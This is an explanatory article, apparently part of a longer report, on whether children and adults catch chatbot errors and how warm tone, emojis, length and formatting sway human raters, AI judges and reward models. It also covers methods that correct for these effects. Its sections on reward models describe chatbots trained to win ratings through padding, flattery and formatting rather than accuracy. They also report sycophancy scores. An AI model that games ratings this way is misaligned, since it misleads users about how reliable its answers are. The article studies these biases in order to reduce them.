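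This is a good habit, but a short test proves little. A chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong will still pass a test of three questions about half the time, since $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. Pupils also tend to know the answers to easy, common questions, which a language model is most likely to get right. The pupil may be mistaken too, for example in thinking that pterodactyls were dinosaurs.

The same chatbot gave another pupil a wrong answer that would be hard to catch. The pupil asked when the first Jordan sneakers were made, and the chatbot replied in one plain sentence that they came out in 1984. Michael Jordan had a pair that year, but shops didn't sell them until 1985.

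Knowing the subject is better protection. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, mention earlier research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily spotted ChatGPT's mistakes on those topics. They also repeat a teacher's story about eighth graders who were looking up prophets for a lesson and wrote down an AI answer stating that "the Christian prophet Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts".

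Dangol and Zhao's team wanted to give children errors they could catch without knowing any facts. They made a game from puzzles in which a grid of coloured squares changes according to a hidden rule that the player must work out from examples. Twenty-one children aged six to 11 solved the puzzles and then had GPT-4o try them. The children expected it to succeed. A six-year-old explained that "AI kind of knows everything". When GPT-4o filled in the wrong squares, the children saw the mistake at once and laughed, and a nine-year-old called one attempt "very very wrong".

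The written explanations were harder to judge. GPT-4o's explanation for one puzzle was that it had turned the middle squares teal and kept the corners white, which made "a frame of teal around a white center". A 10-year-old thought the explanation was right and only the picture was wrong, but an 11-year-old noticed that the explanation contradicted itself, because a teal frame can't have white corners. Both children could compare GPT-4o's answer with the correct grid, whereas a child reading about black holes has no correct answer to compare with.

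Two younger children found a way to check answers without knowing the right one. A seven-year-old kept pressing the button for a new solution and pointed out that "it changes every time", and his eight-year-old partner concluded that the AI "just keeps guessing". Asking again is a useful check because answers that disagree can't all be right. But it won't catch a mistake that a model makes consistently, such as the common claim that there is no gravity on the space station.

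Adults helped each group during the game, and the study had no comparison group or later test, so it isn't clear whether the children became better at judging ordinary answers. The game also used puzzles that GPT-4o was bad at. Newer models solve many more of them, so the same game would now be more likely to teach children that the AI is always right.

Seeing obvious mistakes may still be a good way for children to start learning to check claims. Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles* reports on an experiment with children aged four to seven. They first saw statements about familiar animals, some plainly false, such as that zebras have red and green stripes. Then they heard that all members of an alien species had three eyes, and could check as many aliens as they liked before deciding whether to believe it. The children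 who had seen more false statements about animals checked more of the aliens.

A chatbot that is usually right gives children few such warnings, so they may stop checking its answers just as its remaining errors become harder to spot. An adult could make up for this by having the child question the chatbot about a subject the child knows thoroughly, such as a favourite game, until it makes a mistake.

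## The same facts in a friendly and a neutral tone

The girls who judged ChatGPT's answers saw each one in only one style. One way to test how much style matters is to change the tone and keep the facts the same. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did this in *The Decision to Verify* with 199 adults aged 19 to 78, whose average age was 46.

### Six questions and two chatbots

The experiment worked as follows.

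1. The researchers needed questions that chatbots get wrong. They had planned to use ones that had defeated earlier models, but newer models answered most of those correctly, so they wrote five of the six themselves.
2. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each question until they had one right and one wrong answer, both with working links, and edited the two to have a similar structure.
3. A second version of the chatbot, with instructions to be warm and friendly and use emojis, rewrote these answers. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.
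4. Each participant got either the warm or the neutral chatbot for all six questions. Three of its answers were right and three were wrong, which the participants didn't know.
5. Participants saw the chatbot's answer and then chose one of four options. Before choosing, they could send the chatbot messages, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot.
6. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Participants knew about it and could delete pages from the record.

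Most of the wrong answers were tempting for a reason.

| Question | Right answer | Chatbot's wrong answer | Why it is tempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which animals, apart from primates, first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror? | Bottlenose dolphins | Asian elephants | The elephant study came five years later but became more famous |
| Which single man-eating animal has killed the most people? | The Champawat tigress | The *Anopheles* mosquito | Mosquitoes spread deadly diseases, but they don't eat people |
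| Which country has the most forest per person? | Suriname (at the time) | French Guiana | It has more, but it is a French territory |
| In what year did a country first recognise internet access as a basic human right? | 2009 | 2000 | Estonia passed a law on internet access in 2000 |

Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that sources disagree about the last question, and that a slightly different wording would make 2000 correct. It therefore isn't clear that participants who accepted 2000 were fooled.

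The two chatbots were also closer in warmth than their labels, "warm" and "neutral". On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the warm one 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, which is still above the midpoint. The experiment therefore compares a very friendly chatbot with a fairly friendly one, and using a curt chatbot instead of the neutral one might have produced a larger effect. The warm answers were also longer, since the opening and closing phrases alone added about 20 words.

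### More agreement with wrong answers

Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. The coefficient for warmth was 0.72 (p = 0.030). It is on a logarithmic scale, so the warm tone multiplied the odds of agreeing by

$$e^{0.72} \approx 2.1$$

Someone who would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot 40% of the time would accept it from the warm one about 58% of the time. But the standard error is 0.33, so the odds of accepting a wrong answer could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9 times as high with the warm chatbot. The other results are less clear.

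| What the participant did | Coefficient for the warm tone | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Agreed, all answers together | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Chose the right option when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Chose the right option, all answers together | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.225 |
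| Sent the chatbot a message | −0.72 | 0.5 | 0.388 |
| Opened another AI source | 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.751 |
| Opened an ordinary web page | −0.59 | 0.6 | 0.502 |

In Yazan and colleagues' study, a friendly tone raised agreement by almost the same amount whether the chatbot was wrong or right, but the effect was just inside the usual limit for statistical significance for wrong answers and just outside it for right ones. The paper stresses that only the effect for wrong answers was significant. It suggests that participants who found conflicting information were unsure what to believe, and that the friendly tone nudged them towards the chatbot. A simpler reading is that a friendly tone makes people agree a bit more whether the answer is right or wrong.

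If so, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose a friendly tone makes people ten percentage points more likely to agree with any answer, right or wrong. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, people would get nine more questions in every hundred right and at most one more wrong. A friendly tone could then make people more accurate on average while making the chatbot's errors harder to catch.

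In the experiment, warmth had no clear effect on accuracy. When the chatbot was wrong, one reason for this lack of effect was that there were four options. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer, such as the mosquito, didn't necessarily pick the correct one, the tigress. Some of those who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer would therefore have chosen a different wrong one otherwise.

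The statistical model adjusts for how much participants trusted chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, but participants reported both after seeing the chatbot's answers. If the friendly tone changed those opinions, the adjustment could hide or distort part of the tone's effect.

### Who checked

The experiment showed no sign that tone affected whether people checked, but it can't rule out a large effect. The coefficient for sending a message (−0.72) is as large as the one for agreeing with wrong answers, but far less certain.

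Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open one. Opening more of these pages didn't make participants more likely to be right, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which web pages disagree. People who consulted other AI tools did somewhat better.

Afterwards, all participants explained how they had decided whether to trust the answers. Only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth. Three liked it, but four held it against the chatbot, including one who complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influences people subconsciously. That is possible, but participants may also have noticed the friendly tone and not thought it worth mentioning.

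### Longer explanations

The 20 extra words could affect trust by themselves, because people also trust longer answers more. In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 American adults read language models' answers of three different lengths and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

| Version | Typical length | Content |
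|---|---|---|
| Bare | 9 words | The answer and how sure the model was |
| Short | 24 to 34 words | The same with a brief reason |
| Long | 64 to 115 words | The same with a full explanation |

People were more confident in the short answers than in the bare ones, and most confident in the long ones. The evidence for the difference between short and long answers was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the results were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it didn't.

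The long explanations, of about 100 words, made people more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the *AUC*, the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

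The long answers gave more reasons than the short ones, and a reader may reasonably find an answer with reasons more convincing. But the models gave reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers chose questions that the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants could hardly do better by themselves. In the experiments where they also answered the questions, they usually followed the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

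The wording of an answer could also help readers spot errors, but not if the chatbot is cheerful about everything. People were much less confident when an answer began "I am not sure". Users normally don't see a language model's internal probabilities for its answers, but these separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78). When the researchers looked only at answers whose wording matched these probabilities, people were better at telling right from wrong.

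### Errors that readers can't see

Most adults can barely tell a right answer from a wrong one on a subject they don't know, even when the tone isn't friendly. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer. Some screenshots included a *factuality indicator*, a label or note showing how confident the chatbot was or what sources it had used.

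| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do you care for a snake plant? | Let the soil dry out between waterings and keep the plant out of direct sun | Water it every day and put it in direct sun |
| How fast does a 2 kg block accelerate under a force of 4 newtons, without friction? | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 m/s² | 4 × 2 = 8 m/s² |
| What is the usual starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug? | 100 mg twice a day | 500 mg twice a day |

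On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63, an effect size of 0.16. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 55% of the time, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found.

Among people who saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence, the averages were 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. They were also 3.77 for answers labelled high-confidence and 3.62 for those labelled low-confidence. The researchers had assigned these labels regardless of whether the answer was right, yet the labels made as much difference to the averages as correctness did.

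After the researchers revealed which answers were wrong, participants trusted those answers much less. The effect size of correctness on trust rose from 0.08 to 1.94, and the indicators no longer made any clear difference.

### When emojis and friendliness don't help

Readers who can't judge the content have to rely on other cues, and friendliness doesn't always help the chatbot. In an experiment described in Discover's *Adding smiley emoticons to email makes you seem less competent*, smileys made the sender of a work email seem less competent and no warmer. Gizmodo's *Using Emojis at Work?* reports a newer study in which 243 adults judged invented workplace messages, and emojis sometimes made the sender seem less competent.

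Whether emojis make a speaker seem less competent seems to depend on the setting. *Crisis communication via COVID-19 Chatbots*, by Olk, Tscheulin and Zogaj, cites an earlier experiment on customer service. Emoticons made an employee seem less competent when the customer expected a businesslike exchange, but not when the relationship was more personal. In the paper's own experiment, in spring 2020, 247 people watched a video of a town's chatbot answering three questions about the pandemic, with or without emojis. The emojis made the chatbot seem warmer but had no clear effect on how competent it seemed.

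However, emojis raised the chatbot's rating for informativeness by 0.91 points on a seven-point scale in the versions that stressed what would go wrong without the government's measures, even though the information was the same. This is one of the more direct signs that emojis can make an answer look better than it is, although the effect didn't appear in the versions that stressed the measures' benefits.

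Emojis may also need to match the text. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, people in one experiment rated a travel chatbot's competence at 4.70 when it used plain text, 5.76 when it added matching emojis and 3.22 when the emojis didn't match. If that second-hand account is right, mismatched emojis lowered the rating more than matching ones raised it. But a matching emoji can still mislead, like the wave in an answer about the blue sky.

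More warmth doesn't necessarily bring more trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had adults, most of them around 20, talk to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 that differed in warmth and competence. Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54 points out of seven, and raising it to maximal added almost nothing. Raising competence from minimal to medium increased trust by nearly two points. The content of the answers changed along with the tone, so these figures don't isolate the effect of tone as well as those of Yazan and colleagues, but they suggest that people care more about whether a chatbot seems competent than whether it seems warm.

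A chatbot can also be too familiar. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people liked and trusted a chatbot less when it made claims about its relationship with the user. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 360 people trusted pessimistic chatbots less, but a chatbot's personality had no clear effect on whether they gave to charity.

On the other hand, *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) reports that users of a simulated IT helpdesk rated a chatbot that responded to their emotions as more trustworthy and more competent than one that didn't. But responding to somebody's frustration takes some understanding of what they wrote, whereas anyone can put "Amazing question!" in front of an answer without reading the question.

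### What carries over to children

The basic problem probably does carry over. If adults can hardly spot the wrong dose of labetalol, it would be surprising if eight-year-olds could.

The size of the tone effect in adults doesn't carry over to children, and its direction may not either. Adults may rate a chatbot lower for using smileys because they expect a professional tone, which a child asking about dinosaurs has little reason to expect. Children might also take praise more literally, though they may see through a stock compliment as easily as adults do.

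The findings on checking are even harder to apply to children. Most of the adults looked something up at least once, but they were using a computer with a search button. A young child may not know how to check and may have to ask a parent. Adults who knew terms like "hallucination" (a chatbot's invention of false information) did better when the chatbot was wrong, but few eight-year-olds know the word in that sense.

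Warren and colleagues interviewed three teenagers. One of them, a 17-year-old, said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The same teenager had followed links from chatbots to websites that were fake or didn't exist, but evidently still found links persuasive.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have repeated the design of Yazan and colleagues with children. It would need a few changes.

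1. **Questions.** Each should have a definite answer that most children don't know and a tempting wrong one. For example, the hottest planet is Venus, but many people would guess Mercury, and the largest desert is Antarctica, not the Sahara.
2. **Answers.** As before, there would be a right and a wrong answer to each question, in a warm and a neutral tone. A third version should be neutral but as long as the warm one, to separate friendliness from length.
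3. **Reading.** Younger children would need to hear the answers, so one voice would have to read all of them in the same way. Otherwise the experiment would be testing the voice.
4. **Checking.** Children could look in a short illustrated book or ask an adult in the next room, and the researchers would count how often they did.
5. **Afterwards.** The researchers would have to correct every wrong answer on the same day, and should ask again a week later in case a child remembers only the mistake.

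The number of children needed can be estimated. The girls in the American study accepted 59% of the wrong answers, so suppose that children accept 60% in a neutral tone and 70% in a warm one. If each child sees three wrong answers, the number of children in each group should be roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} \times \frac{1 + 2\rho}{3}$$

where $p$ is the average rate of acceptance (0.65), $\delta$ is the difference to detect (0.10) and $\rho$ is how similar one child's three decisions are. The adults' results imply a $\rho$ of about 0.35. This gives about 210 children per group, or 630 with the third version. That is a lot of children to recruit, but several schools together could manage it. Finding out whether tone affects eight-year-olds more than 14-year-olds would take considerably more.

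Training a chatbot to be warm may also change the facts it gives. The experiment would deliberately exclude this effect by keeping the facts the same in the warm and neutral answers.

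## Why ratings reward length, lists and emojis

The adults in Yazan and colleagues' experiment saw one answer at a time. People who rate chatbots for training or rankings usually see two, so they could notice where the answers disagree and look up which is right. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether raters catch errors this way by planting mistakes in some answers and having raters compare them with correct ones.

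### Long answers with errors against short ones without

GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Six versions were about 100 words long and six about 50. At each length, one version was correct, three had factual errors of increasing severity, and two had spelling or grammar mistakes like those of an English learner. In answers about coping with stress, the minor errors included advice to sleep for ten hours. The major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to practise "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

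The raters were 377 American crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, 20 "experts", GPT-4 itself and Anthropic's Claude 1. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions. Each rater picked the better of two answers or declared a tie, and Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the share of points that A should win from B is

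$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a tie counts as half a point. GPT-4's choices gave long answers with several minor errors a rating of 1206 and short correct answers 1096. A lead of 110 points means winning about 65% of comparisons. In the table, the percentages are the share that each long, wrong answer should win against the short, correct one.

| Rater | Short, correct | Long, several minor errors | Long, several major errors |
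|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1096 | 1206 (65%) | 861 (21%) |
| Claude 1 | 1052 | 1182 (68%) | 979 (40%) |
| Crowd workers | 970 | 1032 (59%) | 1025 (58%) |
| Experts | 1029 | 1024 (49%) | 892 (31%) |

The crowd workers made little distinction between minor and major errors, treating Floga much like ten hours of sleep. The experts were evenly split over the minor errors and usually rejected the major ones, but they made only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are imprecise. People also declared more ties than the models did, which pulls their percentages towards 50. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which collected 90,000 ratings in ten Indian languages, also found that people declared more ties than a model did.

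GPT-4 detected many of the errors. Its ratings imply that it would choose a correct long answer over a long one with several minor errors 83% of the time. But it sometimes pointed out the major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short, correct one. It also rated long answers with correct facts but bad grammar (771) below fluent ones with several major factual errors (861).

GPT-4's instructions asked it to consider the level of detail, which may partly explain why it had preferred the longer answers, since 100 words can hold more detail than 50. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, GPT-4 reversed its order and scored the short correct answers (1158) well above the long ones with minor errors (993). The crowd workers still scored the long answers with minor errors higher, at 1036 compared with 963 for the short correct ones. The more precise question helped GPT-4, which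 could detect the errors, but didn't get the crowd workers to check facts.

### Changing one feature at a time

Length is hard to separate from detail, but deleting an emoji usually leaves the rest of an answer intact. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers with a given feature, removed it, and had several models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. A model with no preference would choose each version half the time.

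| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork-Critic | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 99.25% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 75.75% | 88.75% | 68.5% |
| Emojis | 86.75% | 97.25% | 15% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 77.75% | 28.5% |
| Links | 87.25% | 75% | 64.5% |

*How often each model preferred the version with the feature. Ties count as half.*

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis in 86.75% of cases. FsfairX, a reward model based on a mixture of public ratings, preferred the version without them just as strongly. Whether training makes a chatbot use more emojis may therefore depend on which reward model the company uses. All three models favoured bold text.

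To study human preferences, Zhang and colleagues examined almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. People also tended to favour answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but showed no preference for emojis or links. The answers also differed in content, so the votes are weaker evidence about any one feature than the matched pairs are. Still, a company that replaced human raters with GPT-4 would have rewarded emojis even though the human voters showed no preference for them.

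### How a few ratings become a habit

The reward model passes the bias from ratings to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues tested how many biased ratings this takes. They removed all the examples with lists from a set of ratings and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose versions with lists 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They then added pairs that differed only in whether they had a list, always marking the version with the list as better, and trained the reward model again.

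| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | How often the reward model chose the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The set had 71,600 pairs before any were removed, so 0.7% was at most about 500. Presumably so few were enough because no other ratings in the data gave any information about lists. In ordinary ratings, a good plain answer will sometimes beat a bad list, so producing the same effect would probably take more ratings.

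Zhang and colleagues used several of these reward models to train versions of Llama 3, a small model from Meta, which already used a lot of bold text and lists. Training increased both, even with the reward model that had received no biased pairs. The increase was larger when the chatbot kept writing new answers during training and the reward model kept scoring them. One round of this training with 20,000 questions increased bold text and lists about as much as training on a fixed set of answers to 60,000 questions. Their explanation is that changing the format is easier than improving the content. For example, a model can put "scatters" in bold without getting any better at explaining why the sky is blue.

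### Correcting a ranking for style

A ranking based on votes has the same problem as a reward model, because a chatbot can climb by writing more. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced style control to correct for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula, the standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores:

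$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots after allowing for style, $z$ is the difference in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ is how much voters reward that difference. Without $\gamma z$, this is the formula for training a reward model. For length,

$$z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

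where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two answers. Dividing by the total means that 20 extra words matter a lot when the other answer has 20 words and hardly at all when it has 500. LMSYS also rescales $z$ to make different features comparable, and gives headings, lists and bold text each their own $z$ and $\gamma$.

An invented example shows how a lead can disappear. Chatbots A and B meet 1,000 times.

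| Comparisons | Words from A | Words from B | $z$ | Won by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 300 | 100 | 0.5 | 480 (60%) |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 (50%) |

1. A wins 580 of the 1,000 comparisons, or 58%. Without style control, $\beta_A - \beta_B = \ln(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.32$, a lead of about 56 Elo points.
2. With style control, the 200 comparisons at equal length show the chatbots' strengths directly, because $z$ is zero. They are even, so $\beta_A = \beta_B$.
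3. In the other 800, length has to account for the whole lead. This requires $0.5\gamma = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, so $\gamma \approx 0.81$.

A's lead came entirely from the comparisons in which it wrote three times as much as B, so style control puts the two level.

In the real votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text had coefficients of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If LMSYS rescaled by the standard deviation, as is usual, a chatbot whose answer is one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong rival 56% of the time. That advantage is modest, but many chatbots were close together in the ranking. When LMSYS controlled for style, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

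In April 2025 the site's operators added emojis and tone to the formula, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers by tone from very negative to very positive. According to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for emojis was practically zero (−0.0039). The coefficient was 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0258 for a neutral one, so voters rewarded cheerfulness, though far less than length (0.2381). Before any correction, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 were among the chatbots that dropped in the ranking after the correction.

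LMArena's sample of a very positive answer is cheerful but wrong. Somebody asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The chatbot called this "a very specific and delightful question", used six emojis, named James Dean and listed three sources. It gave the wrong title for one of them, a 1996 biography by Donald Spoto. The right answer is almost certainly William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek* and kept Dobermans. But the sample of a neutral tone is wrong too, because the chatbot failed to write a sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last. The sample of a very negative tone, a brusque reply that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, is correct.

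### When formatting is part of the quality

Voters who prefer lists and long answers may have good reasons. Numbered steps can make instructions easier to follow, and a long answer may include the explanation that a short one leaves out.

Style control can't separate useful length from padding. In the invented example, A might have written 300 words whenever a question needed a proper explanation, and voters might have preferred A because the explanation was good. The table would be the same, and the formula would still attribute A's whole lead to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better. Lengthening randomly chosen answers without adding content would be a better test, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

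The method can only separate the effects of features that somebody has measured. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because lists tend to appear in longer answers and so received some of the credit for length. Similarly, a formula with no term for praise may rate a flattering chatbot as stronger than it is. The formula also has no term for correctness, so the corrected ranking does not account for errors that voters overlook.

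Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that, on the AI company's chatbot ranking, an answer won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. People also preferred answers that took longer to load. They may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but slower chatbots may also have written better answers. Scale AI corrects for loading time, length and formatting, so a chatbot that writes better answers by thinking longer may lose some credit for them.

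### Newer judges

Companies have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 1 with much stronger models, and some of the old biases have shrunk. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 model judges with their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. For each style feature, they took pairs of answers that people had rated, added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. They then counted how many of each judge's correct choices became wrong.

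| Judge | Length | Formatting | Emotional tone | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 22.3% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama), a reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| GRM-Llama3, a reward model | 21.4% | 50.2% | 12.4% | 16.6% |

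These percentages make the better judges look more biased than they are, because some of their wrong choices also became right. Across all 12 biases tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by about two percentage points, compared with more than 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Length and formatting were among the most persistent problems.

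*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested formatting more directly by giving five models the same content as plain prose and with markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and lists. On 30 pairs, four models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and two human annotators averaged 57%. Soumik concludes that the models' preference is a bias and doesn't reflect better readability. The human figure could be well off because it comes from two annotators and 30 pairs, but it is far below the figures for the most biased models.

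The same models disagreed about length. When one answer was nearly three times as long without being better, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to prefer it, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. When Soumik made the shorter answer incomplete by cutting it off, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Evidently they could detect missing content, even if some also favoured padding.

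The most recent AI judges may now penalise padding too heavily. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The order of the answers hardly affected these judges any more, but emotional tone still did. When the researchers padded the better answer, all five switched to the other one often enough to count as biased. This may be partly reasonable, because both answers in each pair were correct and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. Enough padding could make it the worse answer.

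Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a cheaper type of judge that gives each answer a probability without writing any text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. That figure combines cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones, so it doesn't show the effect of cheerfulness alone. But a chatbot trained with such a judge might well learn to be less emotional, whereas training on Chatbot Arena's votes would make it more cheerful.

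### Repairing the reward model

Zhang and colleagues reduced a reward model's bias towards bold text and lists by training it with two scores, one for quality and one for format. Training pushes the link between the quality score and the number of list items or bold words towards zero, so the format score captures that link instead. Before this change, the reward model scored answers with bold text higher 89% of the time and answers with lists higher 92.5% of the time. Afterwards the figures were 50.5% and 53%, with little change in how well it recognised good answers in ordinary chat. They also tried deleting the ratings that involved bold text or lists, but this removed 57% of their pairs and made the reward model worse at recognising good answers.

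Zhou and colleagues train judges on examples in which the worse answer has a feature that judges tend to favor, so that the feature no longer predicts the right choice. The researchers report that this reduces bias with little loss of general ability.

*BiasReducer*, a method from September 2026, avoids retraining. As Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, explain, the last step of many reward models is a weighted sum. The model has already turned the answer into a list of numbers $h$, and its score is $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The researchers find the direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move as answers get longer, and change the weights to

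$$w' = w - \lambda \, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C} \, C$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, moving along $C$ no longer changes the score, but a smaller $\lambda$ leaves some of the effect. Liu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by checking that the edited model still agrees with known preferences. They prepare similar edits for confidence, formatting, sycophancy and emojis, then apply those that matter most for a new set of answers.

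The edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests. The biggest gain was on comparisons from Chatbot Arena that the researchers selected because style conflicted with the voters' choice. The original reward models got 33% of these right and the edited ones got 51%, which is still no better than chance.

The researchers also trained two small chatbots with one of the reward models, before and after editing it. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the chatbots' answers.

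| Chatbot | Training | Average words | Sycophancy score | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 274 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | Original reward model | 331 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | Edited reward model | 285 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 301 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | Original reward model | 318 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | Edited reward model | 291 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

The original reward model made both chatbots wordier and more sycophantic. The edited one made both less sycophantic than they were before training, without making their answers worse. However, another model scored the answers, and its own biases may have affected the scores.

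Better instructions can also help a general model judge answers. Soumik had models reason step by step and score five criteria, then repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters rose by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but other models gained less. Agreement with people is still an imperfect goal, because people also reward length.

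### The people who rate

Human raters haven't improved the way models have. In *Plausibility as Failure* (December 2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three evaluators assess chatbots' answers in three rounds, while two analysts checked both the answers and the evaluations. The evaluators often accepted wrong answers as credible if they were fluent and well organised, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. In one answer, Gemini described the results of a Brussels summit that never took place and linked to respectable sources on related subjects. To answer a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini used 1,551 words and Le Chat, a French chatbot, used 386, but the longer answer wasn't correspondingly better.

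The study is very small, and its tasks and evaluation forms changed between rounds, so it can't show that denser tasks caused evaluators to rely on surface cues. But all participants were academics in communication technology, who should be harder to fool than most raters.

None of these sources reports ratings by children. Scale AI's raters have a median age of 31, the youngest age group is 18 to 24, and 89% have a college degree. Wu and Aji recruited their crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which accepts only adults. Some LMSYS and LMArena voters may have been children, but neither breaks down its votes by age, so nobody can tell what those children preferred.

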